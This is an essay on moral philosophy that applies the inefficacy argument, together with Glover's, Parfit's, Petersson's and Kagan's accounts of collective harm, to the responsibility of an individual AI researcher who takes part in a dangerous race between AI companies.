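# Inefficacy, overdetermination and complicity: the individual AI researcher's responsibility for collective harm

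## What does "I make no difference" mean for one AI researcher?

Philosophers call something a collective harm case when many acts together cause harm, but no single act seems to make a difference to it. A city's traffic pollutes its air, for instance, but the air would be about as polluted with one car fewer. The usual examples are eating meat and burning fuel, and voting raises the same puzzle about good outcomes. Building advanced artificial intelligence may be another case. Several companies are competing to make more capable systems, and some of the thousands of people who do the work believe the competition could end in disaster. Any one of them can answer that it will end the same way whether or not they take part.

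Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI systems, gave the best-known version of this answer in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to keep bad actors from misusing it. He consoled himself, Fortune (2023) reported, with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the same argument unapologetically. *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology. They point out that inventions tend to arrive soon after they become possible, and that different people often make them independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite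 sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They also argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives quick and overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons did. They set aside human cloning because, they say, it would take many decades to bring benefits. They conclude that a company able to build AI to replace workers can only choose between hastening the change and waiting for others to bring it about.

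Double inventions are good evidence that the world did not need Bell in particular, but poor evidence that nobody's choices affect what kind of telephone arrives, or when. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, rejects total technological determinism and holds that people can push some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and colleagues themselves concede something on timing, since nobody can hasten a technology that is bound to arrive on a fixed date. They infer that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and GPT-4 followed in 2022. Two years is very short in the history of technology, but it is substantial for a researcher who thinks that safety work needs time.

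Heads of companies make a similar argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would "do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By writing "nearly", he concedes that one company's absence would cause some delay. By November he had called for AI to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

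### The argument in premises

It helps to have one person in view. Ana is an invented researcher, one of 5,000 at several competing AI companies. The figure is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Take her, to begin with, to do capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems more able. (Safety research is work meant to make them less dangerous, and one project can do both.) Ana thinks that the race between the companies is dangerous, and she goes to work every morning. Her defence is what philosophers call the inefficacy argument:

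1. The harm that may come of the race will be just as bad if Ana stops working as if she carries on.
2. An act cannot be wrong because of a harm if the harm would be just as bad without it.
3. So Ana's work cannot be wrong because of the harm that may come of the race.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject a premise. One premise is a factual claim about research, hiring and competition that evidence could overturn, and the other is a moral claim that facts about AI companies can't settle. Even if both premises are true, Ana could still act wrongly in other ways, such as by misleading a regulator, and it wouldn't follow that her work does any good.

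The argument is a puzzle because it does not depend on anything special about Ana. The other 4,999 can each make it too. If the factual premise holds for every one of them, then nobody does wrong on account of the harm, even though they produce it together and it might never come if they all stopped.

Ana's belief about the danger is an assumption, and many researchers reject it. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up full automation for the sake of medical cures and material abundance. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton answered in October 2026 and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Even Hinton's own statements leave the question open. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports that he thinks humans could turn out to have been better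 off without AI, which is more a worry than a forecast. In an interview that Fortune covered, he put the chance that AI takes control away from people at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and added that nearly all the experts could agree on that. The range is wide enough to include both Ana and colleagues who think her fears absurd. If those colleagues are right, she has no harm to excuse. But one can ask, without sharing her belief, what a person who holds it ought to do.

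The moral premise fits most naturally with act-consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been better or worse without it. If the outcome is the same either way, an act-consequentialist has no ground for condemning the act, even where everyone would be better off if nobody did such things. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, traces the problem to two convictions that most people hold at once: that we ought to join in collective efforts to make things better, and that whether we ought to do something depends a great deal on the difference it would make.

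An act that will probably change nothing may still be a bad bet. Act-consequentialists deal with uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results to get the act's expected value. Venkatesh illustrates this with a gun that has a bullet in only one of its chambers. If the gun has six chambers and someone points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, nothing happens five times in six. But the expected harm is (1/6 × one death) + (5/6 × no death), or a sixth of a death, compared with none for leaving the gun alone, and that is enough to condemn the act. So Ana cannot defend herself by saying that she will *probably* make no difference. She needs the stricter factual premise that her stopping would not lower even the expected harm.

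### Three things the excuse can mean

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an early systematic account of such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He distinguished the claim that my act makes only an insignificant difference from the claim that it makes none. He found two versions of the second claim: that someone else will do the thing if I do not, and that one person cannot change the result. Ana may mean any of these three claims when she says that she makes no difference, and a good reply to one can fail to answer another.

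She may mean that her contribution is tiny. Glover's example is an electric heater that somebody leaves on during a power shortage, when the authorities have asked everyone to save electricity. The whole community may go without power for a hundredth of a second longer as a result. Ana's share of AI progress might be of that order. If 5,000 researchers move the field forward by a year's worth of progress each year, an even share of it comes to about an hour and three-quarters. (That is a way of dividing up the credit. How much later things would happen without her is a separate matter.)

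Glover thinks that people often dismiss the small effects of their actions because they compare them with the size of the whole problem. Saving one person from starvation matters even if the famine continues. For effects that really are too small for anyone to notice, he gives an example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, having developed scruples, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, satisfied that no villager could notice the single bean he took. The villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. Derek Parfit later listed five mistakes that people make in this kind of reasoning.

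Ana may mean instead that others already contribute more than enough, which is overdetermination. Glover borrows an example from the philosopher David Lyons in which eight men push a car up a hill when six would be enough. Each of the eight may be pushing with all his strength, so no contribution need be tiny, yet the car would still reach the top if any one of them stopped. Perhaps the AI companies likewise employ more talent than the dangerous system requires. The answer to Ana depends partly on how sure she can be of this surplus, since if only six men have turned up, every one of them is necessary. It also depends on what the surplus is measured against. Glover notes that when one man stops pushing, the others have to push harder or the car goes up more slowly. Similarly, five thousand researchers may be more than are needed for AI to reach a dangerous level eventually, but no more than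 are needed for it to get there by a given year.

Or she may mean that someone would replace her. Glover's scientist takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he refused. His contribution may be large, and the laboratory may have no spare staff, but someone else would make an equivalent contribution in his place. This is pre-emption, which is what the people quoted above mostly have in mind. Hinton made a large contribution to AI, and his excuse was that somebody else would have made it. Amodei is talking about one company replacing another, and Barnett and colleagues about whole societies. Replacement at one level does not guarantee replacement at another. Ana's employer might replace her within a month, even though no rival would fill the gap if the employer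 itself shut down.

To test whether anyone would replace Ana, we have to know who that person would be and what each of them would otherwise do. We cannot learn this by calculating small chances. Venkatesh shows why. If a company is certain to fill a post, Ana's taking it does not raise the probability that somebody does the work, so the expected difference is zero, however much harm the work does. He finds that writers on climate change confuse the question of replacement with the question of size. One household's emissions may seem not to matter because they are so small, or because emissions are capped and firms can trade permits, so other firms will use any permits freed by the household's restraint. Venkatesh thinks that John Broome, a philosopher who argues that small emissions do expected harm, misread and dismissed some of his opponents because these opponents had not separated the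 two questions.

More than one of these claims may be partly true of Ana. Her work might be a small part of a crowded field, and her likely successor might be a little slower than she is.

Glover found the excuse hard to dismiss. A hired killer or the chief torturer of a police state could offer the same excuse, since somebody will always take such jobs. The common retort, "What if everyone did that?", gave him little help, because the answer depends on what "that" is. The result would be alarming if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but much the same as now if every scientist took such a job only where someone equally good would otherwise take it. Glover also accepted the moral premise that an act that would really make no difference is not wrong, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021).

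Glover challenges the factual premise by pointing to side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, and can campaign against chemical weapons without seeming a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also slightly shift what colleagues regard as respectable work. Glover concedes that such effects do not always outweigh the reasons to take the job. He imagines a scientist with no standing in the field, a large family to support and hardly any prospect of other work, and accepts that the balance could favour the job. Ana's case depends on similar details. She may be too little known for a resignation in protest to reach the whole field, as a famous researcher's might.

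### Reasons now and blame later

The software designer Andy Matuschak (2023), in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, wondered whether designing systems around language models, or even talking about them in public, would make the problem worse. He asked, "Worse enough that I have a moral obligation to desist?" Ana faces the same question about what to do next, and to answer it she has to consider her options and what she can expect from each. The inefficacy argument concerns her instrumental reasons, the reasons for or against an act that come from its possible influence on the outcome. If the argument works, the race gives her no instrumental reason to stop.

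Whether anyone could blame her later is a separate question, which depends on what she knew, what she intended and how hard it would have been to act otherwise. Suppose Ana weighs the evidence carefully, concludes that a more reckless person would replace her, and stays, but her employer would in fact have left the post empty. She has made things worse, but few people would blame her much for it. If instead she never asks what difference her staying makes, because the pay is good, her indifference is a fault even if her work changes nothing.

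Glover suspects that we often confuse admiring people for a choice with judging that they chose rightly. He quotes a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn to the effect that the lie may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not with my help. Glover thinks that we can admire people who live by that and still hold their refusal to be a mistake. Iris Marion Young, whose work on the clothing trade Venkatesh discusses, separates blame from obligation. A factory owner who improved conditions would lose business to a harsher rival, and the workers would be no better off. Young is reluctant to blame such owners, but she holds that they have an obligation to help change the arrangement.

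Hinton has drawn a similar distinction about his own past, between guilty regret for doing what you knew at the time to be wrong and regret over something that you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. ZME Science quotes him as saying he has only the second kind. Sun (2025) reports that he gave his reason in December 2025, saying that when he was helping to develop AI he expected it to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". Unlike his 2023 defence, this plea of ignorance would hold even if nobody else could have done his work. Ana cannot use it, because she already believes that the race is dangerous.

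## Which errors did Parfit find in reasoning about small contributions?

To say how much difference she makes, Ana has to identify her own part in a result that thousands of people produce together. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described five errors in this kind of reasoning, which he called mistakes in moral mathematics. Some of his cases bear on the factual premise of the inefficacy argument, that the harm would be just as bad if Ana stopped. He used others to attack the moral premise, that her work could not then be wrong because of that harm. He withdrew this attack within four years.

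### Dividing up the result

A natural way to measure one person's part in a joint result is to divide the result by the number of people who produced it. Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and tests it on a case he names the First Rescue Mission. A hundred miners are trapped in a shaft while floodwater rises. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all hundred. A volunteer could join three others on the platform or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place.

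If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 100 ÷ 5 = 20 lives. That is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view the volunteer is right to join. But the other four would have raised the lift without her, and the ten people she could have saved die. To repair the view, one could have her subtract the amount by which her joining reduces the others' shares. Each of the four would have saved 25 without her and saves 20 with her, a total loss of 4 × 5 = 20. Her own 20 minus their 20 is zero, so on the revised view she should save the ten instead.

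The repair fails in the Second Rescue Mission. This time only four people can reach the platform, the lift needs all of them, and the volunteer could save fifty others if she went elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners is only 25, so on the repaired view she should leave. But then a hundred people die, whereas only fifty would die if she stayed. To avoid this result, we must also credit her with what she adds to the other three people's shares, which rise from nothing to 25 each, giving her 25 + 75 = 100. By the same reasoning, each of the four saves a hundred lives. The credits add up to 400 for a hundred miners, which would be absurd if they were shares of a total, but Parfit no longer treats them that way.

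That leaves a comparison of outcomes, which Parfit labels C6: "An act harms someone if its consequence is that someone is harmed more." C6 treats benefits the same way, and "more" means more than if the person had acted differently. This differs from the ordinary use of "harm" and "benefit". Under C6, a person can harm someone by being a remote part of the cause, so long as the harm would not have happened otherwise. A person can also save a man's life without benefiting him, if someone else would certainly have saved him anyway. So if nobody else can save another man's arm, a person who can do only one of these should save the arm.

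A blogger who discusses the same rescues in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* knew of no paper defending the share-of-the-total view since Parfit attacked it. The blogger also imagines that each of the four people in the second rescue could save fifty others alone. Together they would do best to split up and save 200, but if the other three are on the platform, each does best to stay. Because C6 compares one person's options while holding everyone else's acts fixed, a group whose members all follow it can do worse than it could have.

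Dividing a harm into shares can still help to assign liability afterwards. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case about the drug diethylstilbestrol in which nobody could establish which manufacturer had supplied which victim. The court made all the manufacturers pay in proportion to their shares of the state's market. Ana has no compensation to divide, because she is deciding what to do next year. Suppose that the race would end in a disaster that kills a million people. An even split among 5,000 researchers would attribute 200 deaths to her, but under C6 the number could be zero, if the disaster would happen without her, or a million, if it would not. Like the volunteer, she must also count what she could do elsewhere, which might be safety research.

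### Two shooters and a set of acts

C6 helps Ana because it implies that she harms nobody if the harm would be just as bad without her. Parfit saw that people can excuse too much by reasoning this way. In his Case One, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given that the other shoots, neither person's shot makes a difference, so by C6 neither harms the man. Anyone who thinks that an act can be wrong only because of its own separate effects must conclude that neither X nor Y acts wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd.

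He therefore added C7: an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm others. This contradicts Ana's moral premise. Even if she proved that the disaster would be no smaller without her, her work could still be wrong because it belongs to the set of acts that cause it.

Under Parfit's C8, the group who together cause a harm is the smallest group whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently. The man would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did not kill him. Because the man would also have lived if just X and Y had both acted differently, C8 includes them and excludes Astaire.

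He also applies C8 to cases where one person kills a victim before another person's attempt takes effect. In Case Two, X tricks a man into drinking poison that causes a painful death within minutes, and Y, acting independently, kills him painlessly before the poison works. The man would have died if either had held back, so the smallest group contains both. In Case Three, Y kills the poisoned man only because he is about to die anyway and because doing so will save someone else. Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him, so X alone is the smallest group, and Y acts rightly.

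C8 gives no single smallest group when more people contribute than are needed. If five people stand on the miners' platform and four are enough, the miners would have died only if at least two had stayed away. Any of the ten possible pairs therefore counts as a smallest group, and Parfit admitted that his principle needed some addition. The problem would be much worse in Ana's industry. If 4,000 of its 5,000 researchers are enough to build the dangerous system, any 1,001 of them form a smallest group. And if new recruits would replace everyone who left, the system would be built even if all 5,000 resigned, so the smallest group would have to include people who have never worked on AI.

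Shrader-Frechette raises further objections to the appeal to sets. Even if a group does wrong, it doesn't follow that each member is responsible, and a person often can't know whether the other acts in the set have taken place. She says governments and companies exploit this by claiming that the other acts have not occurred. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, and thousands of them or their survivors filed claims for injury or death. The courts had compensated ten, because claimants could not prove all the other exposures needed to cause perceptible damage. Ana says that plenty of others are already contributing, which is the opposite excuse, but it also depends on facts about other people that are hard to check.

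### Small chances, small effects

The next error is to ignore very small chances. On one estimate Parfit uses, an American voter in a large state that could go either way has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit each of them would get from the better candidate winning (200 million ÷ 100 million = 2). The vote is therefore worth casting if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit thought one must be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it usually is.

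His other example is a nuclear engineer, who should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one. Small chances also add up if people take them often enough. If a hundred reactors each have a thousand components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically each day, the risk is taken a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly two in three. (Parfit gives no numbers of reactors or components.) If Ana thinks her work has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing on a disaster, she is in the engineer's position and can't treat that chance as zero.

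People make the same error with very small effects on very many people. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody minds losing two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour, perhaps much more than the driver saves. If Ana's work took one minute from each of a million people, the total would be almost two years.

Parfit adapts a case of Glover's to argue that effects too small for anyone to notice can still be harms or benefits that add up. In the Drops of Water, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from intense thirst, and a thousand altruists have a pint of water each. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred altruists have already poured, so every man will get at least a tenth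 of a pint, and none of them could notice a thousandth more. The other nine hundred clearly should pour too, since otherwise the men go without nine tenths of the water they could have had. The reason can't be that each altruist gives one man a whole pint, because no man goes from nothing to a pint when one more altruist pours.

Parfit's Harmless Torturers case has the same structure, with harm in place of benefit. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had one victim, already in mild pain, and turned a switch a thousand times. The victim could not notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he was in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts just as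 wrongly as he used to.

There are two ways to explain why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, as Parfit believes, then each torturer slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, and the total increase is as much pain as he used to inflict on one person. The other explanation appeals to what the torturers do together and does not depend on that belief about pain. Parfit states it as a principle, C12. Suppose that the members of a group would make people suffer if enough of them acted in a certain way, and would make them suffer most if they all did. If each member knows this and believes that enough of the others will act that way, then each does wrong by doing so.

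Parfit tests the two explanations with the Single Torturer, who turns up alone when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes and presses his button once. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the tiny increases in pain that each torturer causes cannot be what makes the acts wrong when the whole group takes part, because the Single Torturer's increases are the same size. In 1984 Parfit was inclined to condemn him, but thought it safer to rest the case on groups because fewer people would object.

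C12 doesn't fit Ana's case neatly, because it requires every member of the group to know that they are causing the harm, and many of her colleagues think there will be no harm. One could relax the condition so that only those who know they are causing the harm act wrongly. Ana would then be at fault, but a colleague who expects no harm would not. This seems acceptable if wrongness depends on what a person has reason to believe.

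Shrader-Frechette objects that Parfit's torturers, with their carefully calibrated switches, are a poor guide to ordinary life. She argues that most real acts raise or lower somebody's risk, but Parfit sorts his cases into harm and no harm and leaves risk out. Her criticism is fair for the torturers but less fair for the whole chapter, which also considers risk in the case of the nuclear engineer. Her point about risk does apply to Ana, whose improvement to a model may be too small for any user to notice and may still raise a risk.

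It also doesn't matter if nobody could trace the harm to her. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, recounts an example by Sven Ove Hansson. A company dumps waste that raises the rate of a common cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, too little to stand out from normal variation. If it had left the waste untreated, the same number of people would have contracted an extremely rare cancer instead, and everyone would have known the cause. Making the victims impossible to identify does not make the dumping less wrong.

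### When there are already enough

Suppose that the water cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when one more altruist arrives. He has no reason to add his pint, because a pint would overflow and be wasted. But if he does add it, his position resembles everyone else's, since any one of the 1,001 could now have stayed away without the wounded men getting less water. Parfit's C13 deals with this by making people's reasons depend on what they believe when they act. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have held back without reducing the benefit. Someone who believes that a group of helpers is too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join. The first thousand altruists had no reason to expect another, so they were right to pour.

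C13 is about benefits, and the chapter has no matching principle for harms. A matching principle would be that if someone believes that a group of people who together do harm is too large, or would be if he joined, he has no moral reason to stay out. Under this principle, if Ana believes that the companies already employ more researchers than the disaster requires, the disaster gives her no reason to leave.

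But under this principle, Y has no moral reason to hold his fire in Case One. Y knows that X is about to shoot, and one bullet is enough, so the group is too large with Y in it. C7 was supposed to condemn Y's shot, so in 1984 Parfit could not have accepted the mirror image of C13 without giving up his verdict on the two shooters.

Harms and benefits may differ here. A man who pours an unneeded pint only wastes his effort, whereas a man who fires an unneeded bullet into somebody seems to do something vile. But it may be vile because he is willing to kill, rather than because of anything the bullet changes. If so, the two men differ in what we should blame them for.

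### Parfit's retraction

Parfit came to much the same view about the shooters. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what groups together do. He now called an act objectively right if a person ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if he ought to do it given what he has reason to believe.

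Parfit uses another case of miners threatened by floodwater to show that a rescuer ought sometimes to do what he knows is objectively wrong. Ten men are in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either, and there is time to close only one of three gates. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. Closing the first or second gate saves five on average, so the rescuer ought to close the third. He can be certain that this is objectively wrong, because one of the other gates would save all ten, but nobody should blame him for it.

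In Case One, Parfit now holds that X and Y together acted objectively wrongly, but that neither did so individually. These claims are consistent because something can be true of a group but false of its members. For example, several people can be strong together even if each is weak. X and Y could together have spared the man's life, but neither could have done so alone.

Whether the two shooters deserve blame is a separate question, and only individuals can be blamed. If neither knew that the other was about to fire, each had every reason to think he was killing a man who would otherwise live. Each acted wrongly in the subjective sense, and Parfit would treat both as harshly as successful murderers, because he thinks that blame, if people deserve it at all, cannot depend on luck. If they planned the killing together, each acted wrongly earlier, by agreeing to it and so making the other more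 likely to shoot. The case is hard when there was no plan but each was certain that the other would fire, as in a firing squad. Parfit says only that blame then depends on why they fired, for instance to obey orders or to spare one another the responsibility. He also warns against dividing a fixed amount of blame between them, since two murderers do not each deserve half the blame that one would.

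In the objective sense, Parfit ended up accepting Ana's moral premise. If the harm really would be just as bad without her, her work is not wrong because of that harm. But she needs the subjective sense when she decides whether to stay, and here the draft supplies something like the missing counterpart to C13. Parfit considers pollution that has passed the level beyond which more polluters do no more damage. If holding back involves no loss and there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will hold back too, each ought to hold back. If there is no such chance and holding back involves some loss, anyone who holds back makes the outcome slightly worse. So a surplus of contributors can remove the reason to stay out, but only for someone with good grounds for being practically certain of the surplus. The change of wording from C13 also matters. Under the draft's definition an unreasonable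 belief justifies nothing, so Ana can't justify staying with a merely convenient belief that her industry is overstaffed.

The retraction doesn't change Parfit's verdicts on the altruists and the torturers, but it makes the explanation simpler. Each pint relieves thirst a little and each button adds a little pain, whatever anyone else does, and these effects add up. Parfit asks why it should matter to an altruist whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from a gutter overhead. He also recasts the Single Torturer as a torturer's innocent nephew, whose uncle offers him a turn on the machine during a holiday, and says that the nephew does wrong. Parfit would still have people think about groups, but only as an aid to the imagination, because drivers who never feel that their own exhaust harms anybody may feel it when they remember that together they may be killing people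 with weak lungs.

### The dispute over participation

Other philosophers kept debating the 1984 version after Parfit abandoned it in a 1988 draft, which acknowledged a large debt to an earlier paper by Frank Jackson. Jackson himself published an attack on the 1984 version in 1997. According to Petersson, Jackson thought that no consequentialist should regard it as a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. If X shoots, he and Y kill the man together, and if X refrains, Y kills him alone. The only difference is who does the killing, which is not supposed to matter to someone who judges acts by their outcomes. Jackson added that a real X could never be sure that Y's bullet would kill the man, so there is an ordinary objection to X's shooting anyway.

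Ben Eggleston replied that who does the killing may matter to how we judge a person's conduct even if it doesn't affect which outcome is better. He used an example of Jackson's in which I must either kill one of your parents or let you kill both, and my conduct is better if I kill the one. Petersson is rightly unconvinced, since the lower death toll is what makes killing the one better.

But Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit's chapter gives conflicting answers about whether participation matters. In the First Rescue Mission, a volunteer gets no credit for joining a platform that already has enough people, yet in Case One each shooter acts wrongly by taking part in a killing that would happen without him. A volunteer who relied on a principle like C7 could persuade herself to join the platform and leave ten people to die. Eggleston does not take the view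 that participation matters to imply that it is always decisive. He also points out that American courts hold each party liable for the whole of a harm that either would have caused alone.

Petersson answers that the two verdicts are compatible, because taking part might count for something and still count for less than ten lives. This removes the contradiction but leaves the weight of participation unknown. In Case One there are no opposing considerations, so the shooters acted wrongly if taking part has any weight at all. Ana has a salary, colleagues she might influence, and perhaps a worse successor to consider, so the amount of weight matters a good deal in her case.

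Petersson mainly proposes that nobody needs to give weight to mere participation. He first doubts that C8's group harms anyone by the test in C6. To apply that test, we must ask what would have happened without the pair of shots. The nearest alternative may be one shot instead of none, in which case the man still dies. Petersson suggests that X's act is wrong because it started a process that would kill the man unless something else killed him first. This is a fact about X's own act and its effects, although the act made no difference to whether the man died. Petersson compares a person who eats poisoned salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, either of which would have killed him at the same moment. We would call both bad for him, even though a haemorrhage can't participate in anything.

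Petersson applies the idea to the collapse of the Newfoundland cod stock, which may well have been overdetermined. A fisherman belongs among those who destroyed the cod if his fishing tended to help bring about the collapse, not because he is in the fishermen's union. By that standard, Ana's contract with an AI company does not make her one of those responsible for a collective harm. A colleague whose experiments all failed and taught nobody anything might not be responsible, while an academic whom no company employs, but whose published method every company uses, might be. Ana's case is closer to the fisherman's than to that of the two bullets, either of which could have killed on its own, because her work could not bring about a disaster if everyone else stopped. Petersson leaves open how such a tendency should weigh against the good that the same act does.

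## Does a small chance of tipping the outcome count against taking part?

If each contribution had a bad enough expected effect of its own, we would not need Parfit's sets of acts or Petersson's tendencies. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that each contribution usually does have such an effect. He accepts the moral premise of the inefficacy argument but disputes the factual one. Most of his argument concerns triggering cases, where most acts change nothing and one act sets off the harm.

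His main example is a butcher. Suppose that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than a customer enjoys eating it. The butcher doesn't respond to individual sales, but orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. A customer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of prompting an order, and each order means suffering for 25 more chickens. The expected harm is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for each one he sold. The size of the crate makes no difference, because if he orders T chickens after every T sales, the expected harm is 1/T × T, which is still 1.

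Kagan also gives a general version. Let n people act, let B be the total harm, entered as a negative number, and let g be the total good that the acts do, so that each act does g/n of good whatever happens. If each act has one chance in n of triggering the whole harm, its expected value is

(1/n)(B + g/n) + ((n − 1)/n)(0 + g/n) = B/n + g/n.

The expected value of taking part is negative whenever the harm is larger than the good. So if it would be better for nobody to act, each person has reason not to. If Ana's race would kill a million people, and her work has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those deaths, its expected harm is 200 deaths, which has to be weighed against whatever good it does. Dividing the deaths evenly also gave 200, but Kagan's figure is the expected number of additional deaths if she takes part.

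Kagan corrects the butcher's story. Suppose that 67 people buy chickens today. The fiftieth customer triggers the second order, but if he had bought nothing, the next customer would have triggered it instead. No single purchase makes a difference unless the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 50 people buy, for example, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. A customer who knows nothing about the total should therefore still put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25. Kagan then imagines that a customer learns from a reliable source that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens. The expected harm of one more purchase is now zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from any side effects.

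### How likely is Ana to be pivotal?

In a case with a single threshold, k, a person is pivotal only if exactly k − 1 other people act. The expected harm of acting is therefore

(probability that exactly k − 1 others act) × B.

Kagan's 1/n is one value this probability can take, but it does not follow from the fact that somebody must have crossed the threshold. If 4,500 researchers take part and 4,000 are enough for the disaster, somebody was the 4,000th to join, but none of the 4,500 was pivotal.

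Suppose the disaster happens if at least 4,000 of the 5,000 researchers take part, and nobody from outside replaces those who stay away. Ana is pivotal if exactly 3,999 of the 4,999 others take part. The probability she assigns to this depends on what she believes about the others.

She might think that each of the others joins independently with probability 0.9. She would then expect 4,999 × 0.9, or about 4,500, of them to join, with a standard deviation of √(4,999 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 21. A total of 3,999 is more than 23 standard deviations below that and has a probability of roughly 1 in 10^98. Multiplying this probability by eight billion deaths still gives an expected number of deaths that is practically zero.

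Or she might have no idea how willing her colleagues are, and treat every joining rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal is then exactly 1 in 5,000. We can model this by giving each of the 4,999 others a random number between 0 and 1, drawing the joining rate the same way, and having a person join if her number is below the rate. The rate is equally likely to hold any rank among these 5,000 numbers, so every total from 0 to 4,999 joiners is equally likely, including the 3,999 that would make her pivotal.

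These answers differ by a factor of more than 10^90, although the threshold, the colleagues and the disaster are the same. The tiny figure comes from assuming that thousands of people choose independently at a known rate. Their total then hardly varies, so Ana has a substantial chance of being pivotal only if the threshold lies close to the expected total. If she took the known rate to be 0.8 instead of 0.9, her chance would jump to about 1 in 71. If she thought the rate could be anything between 0.75 and 0.95, it would be about 1 in 1,000.

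Philosophers have had this dispute about voting. Jason Brennan imagined an election with about 122 million voters, in which the better candidate's victory is worth $33 billion and each voter has a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting her. He calculated that a vote for her is worth about 10^−2650 of a dollar. Zach Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, points out that the same model values the vote at more than a million dollars if that chance is exactly 50 per cent. The model also implies that a candidate who is slightly behind has practically no chance of winning, which is plainly false. Real voters respond to the same news, and polls can be wrong about all of them at once. Researchers' choices also move together. A pay rise, an accident or a colleague's public resignation could change a thousand researchers' minds in the same month.

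Ord's more cautious method, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, doesn't use the coin-tossing model. It assumes only that the probabilities of the possible totals rise to a single peak and then fall. Suppose that the peak lies above the threshold and that Ana sees a 10 per cent chance that the others will fall short of the threshold without her. That 10 per cent is spread over the 4,000 totals from 0 to 3,999. Because the probabilities rise towards the peak, 3,999 is at least as likely as any smaller total, so its probability is at least 0.10 ÷ 4,000, or 1 in 40,000. With a million lives at stake, that is at least 25 expected deaths. If she sees only a 1 per cent chance, the minimum is 1 in 400,000, or 2.5 expected deaths. To defend a figure like 1 in 10^98, she would have to be almost that certain that the disaster will happen without her.

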